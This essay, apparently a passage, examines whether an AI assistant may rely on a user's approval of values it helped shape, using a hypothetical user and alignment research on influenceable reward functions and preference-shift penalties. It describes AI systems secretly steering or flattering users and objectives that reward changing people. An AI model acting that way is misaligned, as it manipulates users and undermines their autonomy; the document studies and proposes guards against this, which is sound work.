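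This weakness is the same for everyone who relies on the evidence. If Nora moved to a rival company's assistant, her approval from the past year would be no stronger evidence for the new assistant than for the old one. So if the old assistant has less right to rely on that approval, there must be a further reason.

### Consent after the fact

Philosophers writing about paternalism have argued since the 1970s over whether someone's later approval can justify what another person did to her. Dworkin suggested that it might for children. A parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restriction. He called this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. For adults, he relied instead on protections that rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses.

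*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) bases a general theory of paternalism on consent. A paternalistic act seems to violate a person's right to non-interference, but the person can give up that right by consenting. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes Carter's condition, which the person can meet before or after the act. To meet it afterwards, the person must either consent explicitly or be disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

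According to Phipps-Morgan's *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012), Carter held that later consent cannot justify interference if the interference itself caused the consent, because this would reward anyone who could manufacture it. Someone who interferes with a person may not win her consent by brainwashing her, distorting what she wants or believes, or withholding relevant facts.

History C breaks this rule, because the operator withheld the fact most likely to change Nora's mind. History B is less clear, because the developer kept quiet about its training, but not in order to make Nora approve of leaving the choir. A stricter reading that excluded any approval the influence caused would also exclude history A, where the assistant's honest reasons helped to cause her approval. The rule only makes sense if it is about distortion and concealment, so anyone applying it to B still has to decide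 whether slanted praise distorts a person's preferences.

Carter's critics think there is an earlier problem, because approving of something afterwards is not consenting to it. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, imagines that his wife leaves him for another man and breaks his heart. He later marries someone he loves more and realises that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, his first wife could hardly claim that he had. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats Tziporah Kasachkoff's example that a theft does not become borrowing when the owner later approves of it. Gunderson adds that a right would protect people very little if we always had to wait to see whether they would waive it.

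A harder case comes from a 2013 video in which a man called Clayton pushes his girlfriend Jessica off a cliff on a canyon swing while she begs him not to. She explained afterwards that she had told him to push her if she couldn't jump, and that once she was back on the ground she was glad he had. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) argues that Clayton still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent by the time he pushed. Sun's argument is about people's control over their bodies, so it doesn't carry over directly to their values. But the case does show that being sincerely glad of an act doesn't settle whether it was all right.

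Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tries to defend the idea by separating consent from gladness. On his account, you consent to something if you don't mind it, in the sense that you give up any claim to complain or demand compensation, and you can take this attitude before or after the event. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You can be very glad of the prank and still demand compensation, in which case you haven't consented to it.

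This distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of Chwang's argument. When Nora says the assistant helped her find out what she cares about, she is expressing gladness. In history C, she has not given up any complaint against the operator, because she doesn't know she has one.

Chwang also considers a mad scientist who brainwashes people into consenting afterwards. He replies that the opinion they held before the brainwashing surely counts for more, and that consent produced by bypassing a person's rational processes is worthless whether it comes before or after the act. That seems right, and it means the problem is how the consent arose rather than when. He admits that he doesn't specify which causal routes to consent are acceptable, so his answer works for brainwashing but doesn't settle cases of slow steering.

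The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* suggests a more modest role for what people think afterwards. It uses Mill's example of someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge and may not know the danger. If a passer-by stops him and he then condemns the interference, stopping him was still justified, but any further interference would be wrong. His later opinion determines what others may do from then on. Similarly, Nora's wishes in October are a good reason to leave her Thursdays free, but they don't make the steering in the spring acceptable.

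### The crew and the Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, because the Sirens' song will drive him mad. Sun describes a variation by Tom Dougherty in which the song of the Subtle Sirens leaves listeners sane but permanently changes what they want, so that they calmly and rationally give up their old goals for a life of listening. Dougherty thinks that if the crew still refuse to untie Odysseus, they are wrongly holding a rational person against his will.

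Dougherty's verdict is about the crew, but we can also ask what the Sirens may do. Suppose they profit from every sailor who stays. If the crew must now respect what Odysseus wants, it doesn't follow that the Sirens may cite his wishes as proof that they were entitled to sing to him. Nor may they treat his new love of the song as permission to sing him another, one that will make him want to give them his ship.

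The law treats many contracts similarly. If a seller uses fraud to get a buyer to sign a contract, the buyer can usually choose whether to cancel it or keep it. The seller can't hold the buyer to it, and a neighbour who disapproves can't cancel it. The buyer's signature therefore has a different effect on the seller than on the neighbour, and we can explain why without deciding whether it was "really" his.

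The power to give permission is supposed to protect a person from others. If the operator could give Nora whatever attitudes it needed her to have, the operator, not Nora, would control the permission, even if it happened to be right that solitary work suits her. The operator therefore has less right than a friend to rely on her approval, although her approval is equally weak evidence for both of them.

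The assistant should still help with Thursday. Refusing would override Nora, as the crew would override Odysseus if they kept him tied up, and it would be absurd if she could get help from any diary app except this one. But suppose she asks whether to visit her sister less often. In history C, the assistant should not reason that she prizes solitude and would therefore be happier with fewer visits, because that would use the result of its earlier steering as a reason for more steering. In history A, it can fairly mention her love of solitude as one consideration, since she formed that value after hearing both sides.

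In history B, nobody set out to gain Nora's permission for anything, so the comparison with fraud is weaker. It becomes stronger once the developer discovers the slant. If the developer then leaves the training unchanged because users like Nora say they are happy, it is relying on approval that it knows the slant helped to produce.

Structuralists can accept all of this. They can say that Nora's values are fully her own and that the operator may not profit from having tampered with them. But they will resist the claim that the friends also have less reason to respect those values. That claim requires a historical account.

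### Better off by whose standards?

Many policymakers judge an intervention by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, Sunstein and Paul (2024) connect this test with the liberal political tradition, because it gives authority to the people who make the choices. The test seems to respect their judgment, and to promote their welfare if they are uniquely placed to know what makes them better off.

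But Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no single answer for choices that involve transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences that teach someone what something is like and also radically change her, for example by altering her core preferences. Falling in love for the first time is one example. After such a choice, people might be happy whichever option they took. Paul and Sunstein think facts about welfare may sometimes settle which option is better, although there are serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

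Nora changed more slowly than someone falling in love, but her case raises the same problem. She left the choir and is glad of her projects, but if she had stayed, she would probably be glad of that today. Asking whether she approves therefore can't show which was better for her. This problem is greater for an AI than for a government that nudges people once. Over a year of conversation, an assistant might be able to change Nora in any of several ways, and each would pass the test because she would be pleased with the result.

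The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person who faces such a choice a little like a group making a joint decision. Her past, present and future selves may value things differently, so she gives each a weight and chooses the option that does best on the weighted average. In a later paper, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, he applies the idea to Paul and Sunstein's problem.

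Here is a simplified version with invented scores out of ten. The Nora of a year ago gives life in the choir 8 and solitary work 3. If she stays, the later Nora also gives the choir 8. If she leaves, the later Nora gives solitary work 9. With equal weights, staying averages 8 and leaving averages 6. Leaving scores higher only if the later Nora gets more than five sixths of the weight. This approach therefore counts her present enthusiasm but weighs it against what she cared about before.

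The method needs a common scale, and it's hard to know whether the later Nora's 9 means she is more satisfied than the earlier Nora was at 8, or just that she scores more generously. Somebody also has to choose the weights. That may be tolerable when Nora is deciding for herself, but it would be worrying if the assistant chose them, since it could give most of the weight to the self it was about to create. Even with fixed weights, an assistant could raise the total by turning her into someone who is delighted with very little. Pettigrew's approach is therefore more helpful to a person deciding how to change than to an AI deciding whether it may change that person.

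### Does discounting her approval demote the present Nora?

Structuralists have a serious reply to all attempts to discount what Nora now approves of:

1. The assistant has to treat Nora in some way, and somebody's standards must decide how.
2. If they are not the present Nora's standards, they must be those of an earlier Nora or of someone else.
3. The earlier Nora has no right to run the present one's life, and outsiders who impose their own standards on a competent adult are being paternalistic.
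4. So the assistant should go by the standards that Nora has now.

The third step is plausible in ordinary cases. Phipps-Morgan describes a dieter who tells her friend to stop her from gorging herself at a feast. At the feast, the dieter reconsiders and decides that the diet never suited her character. Phipps-Morgan argues that the friend should respect this decision, because autonomy includes being able to revise one's judgments. A structuralist will say that Nora also reconsidered, and took months to do so.

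If Beth the philosopher does not own her new devotion to work, as Mele argues, her old values may not have authority either, since the brainwashers removed them. She may then have no values with authority over how she spends her Sundays, and her friends would have to rely on what seems good for her. Christman's view does better because it relies on the present person's judgment and requires only that she be well informed. But if an influence has also shaped the standards by which she would judge it, Nora may give the same answer after she is informed as she did before.

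The distinction between the crew and the Sirens answers most of the objection. The objection is right that any policy for Thursday evenings other than Nora's own would put someone else in charge. But the assistant can decline to treat her approval as permission for more steering without imposing her earlier self's standards or anyone else's. It can stop favouring one side, tell her what it knows about the past year and let her live as she likes.

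Sometimes, though, the assistant can't avoid taking a position. Suppose Nora asks whether she should accept a job in a remote town where she knows nobody. Any useful advice has to weigh solitude against company, and if the assistant gives her love of solitude less than its full weight, it gives something else more weight. The structuralist is right that this has a downside. The assistant could reduce it by relying on other standards that Nora holds now and that the assistant had no part in forming.

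In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) draw attention to one group of such standards, preferences about how one's preferences are formed, which they call preference-change preferences. Nora may have always disliked sales patter and wanted to hear both sides before making a big decision. If she still feels that way, an assistant that gives her both sides about the remote job is following her own wishes. This only works if the assistant has left those preferences alone, and the assistant can learn from them only how she would like to find out how much solitude is good for her, not the answer.

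### The objection from education

Parents and teachers also produce the approval that people later give them. Chwang credits the point to Haley Richmond, who observed that in almost any successful upbringing, parents restrict their children in ways the children come to appreciate, on the basis of values that the parents also taught them. The objection runs as follows:

1. Parents and teachers instil the standards by which children later approve of how they grew up.
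2. Parents and teachers may rely on that approval.
3. An AI that shapes its users' standards does the same kind of thing.
4. So an AI may rely on its users' approval too.

Cult members also raise children who are grateful for their upbringing, so grown children's approval isn't enough to distinguish a good upbringing from indoctrination. Telling them apart requires some further difference, and the historical accounts offer several.

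Mele would say that good education doesn't bypass the pupil's capacities. This distinguishes a teacher from a brainwasher, but it helps less with the case of a cult that starts with infants, who have few capacities to bypass. A better answer is that a child has to get her first values from somewhere, whereas the assistant could have left Nora's love of singing alone.

That answer doesn't cover adult education. An accountant who takes an evening class may come to love opera, though nobody needed to change him. Christman's test works well here. If the accountant learned exactly how his teacher's recordings and explanations had won him over, he would be unlikely to feel that opera had no place in his life. The test works less well for the cult, whose children might be equally untroubled, so Christman has to say that an upbringing that prevents questions also distorts their reflection. This is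 plausible for a closed cult, but it doesn't help with Nora's case, because she could always ask questions.

The second step of the objection is weaker than it looks. Good parents don't usually justify their decisions by their children's gratitude. In Husak's example, four-year-old Billy would eat nothing but ice cream, and his father withholds it until Billy finishes his vegetables. Husak thinks the father is justified even if Billy grows up stubborn and never appreciates it. His reasons are that the interference is slight, health is obviously valuable, the method is likely to work, Billy is in no position to decide for himself, and parents have special duties to their children.

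Hardly any of this applies to Nora. She is a competent adult, people reasonably disagree about the value of solitary evenings, and a company's assistant has nothing like a parent's duties to her. If the assistant has to appeal to her approval, that is partly because it lacks the reasons parents have.

Teachers who rely on approval usually have better evidence than the assistant has. A former pupil who is grateful at thirty has spent years among people who never met the teacher, and some of them will have criticized his school. The user approves of the assistant while she still talks to it most evenings. Adult gratitude can also be unreliable. Peter Gardner, whom Chwang quotes, points out that people look back through "rose-tinted spectacles" and tend to dismiss the sufferings of the young, including their own. Chwang replies that people can be just as unrealistic about the future when they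 consent in advance. Both points are fair, but approval from outside an influence is still better evidence than approval from inside it.

So the objection refutes the view that causing an approval is enough to make it worthless. But it doesn't show that the assistant may rely on Nora's approval in histories B and C, because a teacher who secretly slanted his lessons couldn't rely on his pupils' approval either.

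### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Thousands of people have defended an attachment that an AI helped to produce, and OpenAI, which made the AI, had to decide how much this should count. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. The company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many of them under the slogan #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Users protested again after OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February, adding that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

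Huiqian Lai (2026) studied 1,482 of the protesters' social media posts in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and did not want to start again. Others had come to see it as a companion that no other model could replace. Lai also found that people resented having no choice, and that this turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. The posts come from people who cared enough to protest in public, so they can't show how common such attachments were. They also don't show how far the attachments came from the model's training rather than from the users' own needs.

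On Frankfurt's view, the origin of an attachment would not matter anyway, because love can have any cause. A man who wholeheartedly cares about his conversations with GPT-4o has a reason to want them to continue, and his attachment should count as much as any other. Someone who missed the model but was embarrassed about it would be in a different position, because the attachment would not be wholehearted. A person who had merely arranged her work around the model may not have been attached to it, but she could still complain about the disruption, as any customer could.

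Mele's conditions give little reason to discount most of the protesters. Nobody replaced their values overnight, and for many of them the attachment probably added something to their lives without removing anything. The worrying cases would be those in which flattery gradually displaced friends or commitments that a person had cared about, and she could no longer shed the attachment. If a view like Cyr's were extended from responsibility to autonomy, such an attachment would count for less, but it would still count. Pérez de Calleja's emotional condition raises a different doubt, about users who needed the model's warmth so much that they could not seriously consider doing without it.

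Christman's test suits this case unusually well because some of the relevant history was public. Newspapers had reported on the flattery in April, and OpenAI had described its own role. A protester who knew this in August and still wanted the model back had already passed a rough version of the test. It was rough because the update OpenAI withdrew was not the version people missed, and few users could have known how months of training on feedback had shaped the personality they liked. Still, that protester's continued wish for the model is better evidence of non-alienation than anything Nora has given.

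Outsiders therefore had good reason to take the protesters' attachment seriously. People who told the protesters that they had no real reason to be upset were claiming to know more about strangers' lives than they did. The attachment carried less weight for OpenAI in one respect, because the company could not justifiably treat the protests as proof that GPT-4o had been good for its users, or as permission to make the next model harder to leave. OpenAI had also earned money from the attachment, since it restored the model only for people who paid.

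But OpenAI could not use the same doubt in its own favor. If a seller tricks a buyer into signing a contract, the buyer may still enforce it, and the seller can't escape it by citing his own fraud. OpenAI had not defrauded its users, but the reasoning is similar. If its training had helped to make people depend on GPT-4o, that gave it more reason to withdraw the model gently. OpenAI did not have to run GPT-4o forever, but it owed users more than they got in August 2025, when many learned of the model's removal only after it had happened.

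## Rules for AI systems that change what their users value

After people became attached to GPT-4o, OpenAI had to decide how much that attachment should count. Developers face a similar question earlier, when they choose what to train a model to achieve and which kinds of influence to forbid. Telling the model to satisfy its users' preferences doesn't answer the question, because the model's replies may shape those preferences.

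*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget the instruction and order her fast food. If its developer trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and feels fine about it. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it at the start.

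### A model in which the scoring can change

Engineers usually describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also has a reward function, which scores every step. The AI learns to maximize its expected total score. Because the reward function is fixed, the model cannot represent a person who changes her mind about what deserves a high score.

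Carroll's team replace the single reward function with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s′* and a new cognitive state *θ′*. The same step can therefore have two scores, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) and R_θ′(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and nothing in the model determines which the AI should maximise. The team call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

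The main example is Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob now scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once he believes them, he scores being shown more of them at 100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, it should leave him alone over two steps, since 10 + 10 is more than −100 + 100. Over three steps it should convert him, since that gives a total of 100 and leaving him alone gives 30.

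### Nora in two periods

The same thing can happen in a less dramatic case. Suppose the assistant can either leave Nora alone or cultivate her by talking to her in ways that turn her towards solitary work. Her values change between the first period and the second only if it cultivates her. The scores are invented.

| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, by her original values | 5 | 5 | 10 |
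| Cultivated, by her original values | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cultivated, by her new values | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If Nora's initial self judges both periods, the assistant should leave her alone, which scores 10, rather than cultivate her, which scores 6. If we judge each period by the values she holds at the time, cultivating her scores 4 in the first period and 9 in the second, so it beats leaving her alone by 13 to 10. If her final self judges both periods, cultivating her wins by 17 to 10.

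Like Pettigrew's method, the last two results depend on scores being comparable across selves. Suppose the new Nora just gives higher scores for the same things, and we halve her scores to correct for this. Cultivating her then gets 8.5 whether each period's self or the final self judges, and leaving her alone scores higher in both cases. The comparison by her initial self doesn't have this problem, because the same person gives all the scores.

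Letting each self score how strongly it feels would not help much. Carroll and colleagues point out that today's Bob could block his conversion by giving it a low enough score, the converted Bob could outweigh that with a higher one, and so on without end. They also note that adding up scores over time is a disputed way to measure how well someone's life is going.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The results for Nora below apply each objective to the invented scores.

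| Objective | Whose values count | Result for Nora | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leave her alone, 10 to 6 | It can hold people to values they would have outgrown. |
| Real-time reward | Hers in each period | Cultivate her, 13 to 10 | It rewards making people easier to please. |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Cultivate her, 17 to 10 | It ignores all her earlier objections. |
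| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Leave her alone, 10 to 6 | It gives up on helping people improve their values. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each period, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave her alone, since cultivating her breaks the rule | It may leave the AI with almost nothing to do. |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Leave her alone, 5 to 4 | It misses later costs and can still reward influence. |
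| Privileged reward | Those of a self the designers pick | Depends on the pick | The designers have to justify their pick. |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Leave her alone, since her original self would lose | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

The team found that each objective either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. They think common training methods resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies is more like final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

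Initial reward has the advantage of giving the AI no credit for satisfying preferences it has created. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and will try to win him back if he starts to doubt them. Initial reward can also push someone away from the values he started with. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate living as one. An AI that serves his initial preferences gets him to become a poet and then keeps urging him on, however miserable he is.

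Real-time reward gets worse as the AI plans further ahead. Carroll's team prove a theorem about cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. An AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the person's long-run average score would be higher after it than it could ever be without it. Nora scores each period 9 after the change and 5 without it. Even if the first period of cultivation were so unpleasant that she scored it −100, her total would be higher after 27 more periods than if the assistant hadn't changed her.

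Planning only one step ahead does not reliably stop a system from changing what its users value. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will tend to use it. A myopic assistant leaves Nora alone only because the first period of cultivation scores 4. In history B she enjoyed the praise from the start, and if that had raised the first period's score to 6, the myopic assistant would have cultivated her too.

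### Scoring the path instead of the person

These objectives differ mainly in which of Nora's selves does the judging. A historical account concerns how she became that self. Suppose that open discussion (history A) and secret steering (history C) would lead her to the same values and the same scores. Initial, real-time and final reward would then each rank the two histories equally, because the scores don't reflect how her values changed.

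This is the problem of Mele's psychological twins in mathematical form. Real-time reward is the closest of the eight to a structural account, since it scores each moment by the person's evaluations at that moment, however she formed them. But a structuralist can believe that Nora's new values are hers and still not want anyone to build a machine that creates whichever values score highest.

Carroll et al. come close to raising the same difficulty with an example about exercise. Diana is scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores being nudged at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at 100 and wishes the AI would nudge her whenever she is tired. The states, actions and scores are exactly the same as in Bob's case, so no formula that uses only these can recommend different actions for the two. Yet many people would want the AI to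 nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

A historicist can say that the description leaves out a difference between the two cases. Diana can recognize a nudge and stay on the couch, while Bob's conversion may depend on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that a fuller description would distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant.

Their mathematics allows an objective to depend on the entire trajectory, including every action the AI took. They prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any such objective if each state contains a record of everything that came before. We could therefore deduct points for secret steering. With a 6-point deduction, secretly cultivating Nora earns 7 in real time, which is worse than leaving her alone, while openly persuading her still earns 13. But if her final self does the judging, secret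 steering still earns 11 and beats leaving her alone.

A large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed deduction for manipulation. Mele and Christman don't treat later happiness as something that could make up for manipulation, at least when the question is whether a value is one's own. A strict constraint fits their views better. The assistant may not secretly steer the user, whatever the score, and it chooses only among the remaining options. Designers would still need a way to recognise steering, and they would still have to choose which of the user's selves to rely on when ranking the permitted options.

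### Limits on how far someone may be moved

It is easier to measure how much a person changes than whether someone changed her in a bad way. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that loses points for moving people away from "safe shifts", which are changes the designers trust not to be very harmful. The team used two safe shifts, one in which the person keeps her initial preferences and one in which she changes as she would under random recommendations.

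To measure the distance, they score the items a user chose under the recommender twice, first by her current preferences and then by those she would have had on the safe path. A larger difference means that her enjoyment depends more on her having changed. The recommender then trains on a weighted sum of her present enjoyment and the two safe-path scores.

The team tested this on simulated users. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, the first score fell to 5.28 and the second rose to 6.21. The penalty therefore reduced engagement by about 30 percent, but the recommender now offered things that users would have liked before they started using it. Nobody knows whether real people would respond similarly, and the researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulating users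 increased engagement.

The baselines are hard to apply to Nora's case. Someone could spend an evening watching a random set of films, but couldn't have a conversation with a chatbot that gives random replies. If the baseline is Nora staying as she was, history A gets a penalty too, although the assistant only gave her honest reasons. Carroll and colleagues themselves say they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people the same.

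Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this idea into a limit instead of a penalty. They compare the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, and measure how far apart the person's expected preferences would be at each time *t*:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

Here θₜ is her state of preference at time *t*, E is the average over the ways things might go, and *d* is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if it meets two conditions:

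- Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, so that the differences, added up over the whole period, stay within an influence budget *B*.
- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max for every *t*, so that the difference is never greater than a fixed cap.

Suppose Nora's taste for solitude would stay at 2 on a ten-point scale without the assistant, but rises to 3, 4, 5 and 6 over four months with it. The differences between the two scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which use up 10 points of the budget in total. A cap of 3 on each month's difference would stop the assistant in the fourth month.

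The formulas have some odd effects. The cap limits how far Nora is from the baseline at any moment, however slowly she got there, though Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. The budget counts a lasting change again every month, so even a tiny permanent change would eventually exhaust it, while a large but brief one might not. Because the measure compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to make Nora much more solitary or much more sociable could seem to have no influence. These faults look fixable, for example by limiting the change from one month to the next.

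Kanwal and Tran leave open the deeper problem of which baseline to choose. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they admit that no intervention is a poor baseline if a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. If Nora's baseline were a fair-minded assistant like the one in history A, which seems a natural choice, the measured influence of the secret steering in C would be zero by the end, because she ends up with the same values in both histories. The budget is historical in that it compares ways her values might develop, but it doesn't distinguish between an assistant that uses reasons and one that uses tricks.

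Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints, so their proposal as a whole is part historical and part structural. One of these constraints limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals and deeper values. It is structural because it tests how her attitudes fit together. Another requires that, looking back with her final preferences, she endorses what happened. That is also structural, and Nora would meet it in all three histories.

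A further constraint, which protects Nora better, forbids the AI to increase, on average, the factual error in any belief that shapes the person's preferences. If Nora misread the assistant's warmth in history B and this helped to change her values, the assistant would violate the constraint. But the assistant could still influence her values with a true reminder every Thursday about her unfinished chapter, because that needn't give her any false belief.

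### Removing the reward for changing people

Another approach lets people's values change but gives the AI no incentive to change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what outcome we want. A person's preferences are a typical example. During training, the AI gets credit only for effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate part. The designers calculate this credit using the preferences the person would have had under some default, such as keeping her current ones.

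The paper illustrates the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 by a long path and 10 by a short path, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained by the new method takes the long one, because its training calculates the reward as if the person were still there. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

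In Nora's case, the method scores both courses of action as if she kept her original values, so leaving her alone scores 10 and the alternative scores 6. If a friend then gets her interested in solitary work, the assistant can help her with it. The assistant responds to what she now values but has no reason to produce values that suit it, which is close to the difference between Odysseus's crew and the Sirens. The test is historical because it concerns why the AI acts as it does, much like Pepp and colleagues' proposal about manipulation.

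An AI with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. They conclude that the method makes an AI safe only if its unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. The method might not prevent History B. If the assistant praises Nora's projects because she enjoys the praise today, it can wear away her interest in singing without gaining anything from the result.

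### Asking people how they want to change

All these methods restrict change that people might welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise both the penalties and the method of Farquhar's team for this. They say that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to enjoy mushrooms would benefit him by shifting his preferences, but measuring the shift alone could not show that he wanted it.

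A meta-preference is much like one of Frankfurt's higher-order desires, so whether someone wants to like mushrooms is a structural question. Preference-change preferences, which the old Nora had if she disliked sales patter, are about how a preference changes. Franklin and colleagues argue that a person can want to have a preference and still object to how it came about. Someone may want to like exercise and be happy for a friend to talk her into it, but not want an app to do it by making her ashamed of her body. A rule that respects both kinds of preference is partly structural and partly historical, and it resembles Christman's view in letting the person decide which influences are acceptable.

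In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about its direction. The remaining 82 percent would not necessarily be happy to have an AI change their values. Because people differ about this, there is reason to ask each person what she wants.

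Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users before their preferences change. A recommender that could predict how a film would alter a user's preferences could check whether she was comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her its estimate of her preferences and let her correct it. If the assistant in history B had told Nora in the spring that she seemed to be losing interest in the choir, she could have replied that she just didn't have much to say about singing.

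This kind of consent requires a forecast that no assistant can make very precisely. It would also be absurd to make Nora approve a form before every conversation that might affect her. A more workable version would let her set general terms at the start, such as "tell me the other side before I give anything up", which the assistant would follow unless she changed them.

Ashton and Franklin admit the main weakness, which is that an AI could change the person's meta-preferences first and then change everything else with her permission. They say that nobody knows how easy this would be. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* gives a reason to worry about this even if nobody intends it, since a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If Nora says in October that she no longer wants to hear the other side, a year of warm agreement may be part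 of the reason. Instructions she gave before using the assistant avoid this problem, but holding her to them forever would repeat the mistake of initial reward. It seems best to let her change the terms at any time, but to have the assistant first remind her what she used to want and why.

### Rules in ordinary language

The same distinctions apply to rules written in words, which is how legislators and developers mostly write them. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues quote, prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behavior" in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. (Legislators changed the wording before the act became law in 2024.) The draft's test is mainly historical, because it concerns the technique and the purpose and makes no exception for people who end up pleased. Unlike Mele's and Christman's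 accounts, it also requires harm.

This wording would not have covered history B, because nobody in it set out to distort anything. The operator in history C did, but Nora read every remark, so it is debatable whether the technique was subliminal. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove that Nora, who was content, had suffered psychological harm. The narrow wording may still be defensible in a law, because a state that punished every influence on people's values would have to judge which values they ought to have. A developer can hold its own product to a higher standard.

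A developer might, for example, forbid its assistant to influence people in any way that the assistant would be unwilling to disclose to them. This is a historical test, and the secret instruction in history C fails it. The test works less well in history B, where the assistant may pass because neither it nor anyone at the company has noticed the slant. The rule would also have to require looking for such patterns, for instance by counting how often the assistant praises different parts of its users' lives. Even then, the assistant could be willing to disclose an influence without ever doing so, and Nora can't object to something she has never heard about.

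Another possible rule would allow an assistant to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If she considers only whether she is happy with how things are, the test is structural, and Nora passes it in every history. If she must also learn how the reliance came about, the test is mixed and close to Christman's. A developer that adopts such a rule should therefore specify what users need to know when they reflect. Otherwise its staff could apply the easier version without realising there was a harder one.

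Some rules are about the conversation itself. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears that people who let AI systems frame their choices will end up with "autocomplete for life". He prefers AI that asks questions and supports open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did. This standard is historical because it concerns how people reach their judgments rather than what they conclude.

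One objection is that every question steers a little, so an assistant can't avoid influencing people. Defenders of nudges (ways of presenting options that make some choices more likely) similarly argue that options have to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that many choices can be presented in plenty of equivalent ways that lead to roughly the same results. This reply is fair for a single choice, such as whether to join a pension plan. It is less reassuring over a year of conversation, because an assistant that always asks Nora how the project is going, and never how rehearsal went, could change her a good deal with questions alone.

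A developer could also tell its assistant to protect people's agency, but this is vague until someone defines agency. If it means being able to reason and make decisions now, the requirement is structural, and Nora already meets it. In Kanwal and Tran's more useful version, an AI that is unsure what someone really wants should favour whatever keeps that person's options open, including their ability to change their mind. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide which Nora is the real one. When she first wondered about leaving the choir, an assistant following it might have suggested that she take a term off before giving up her place.
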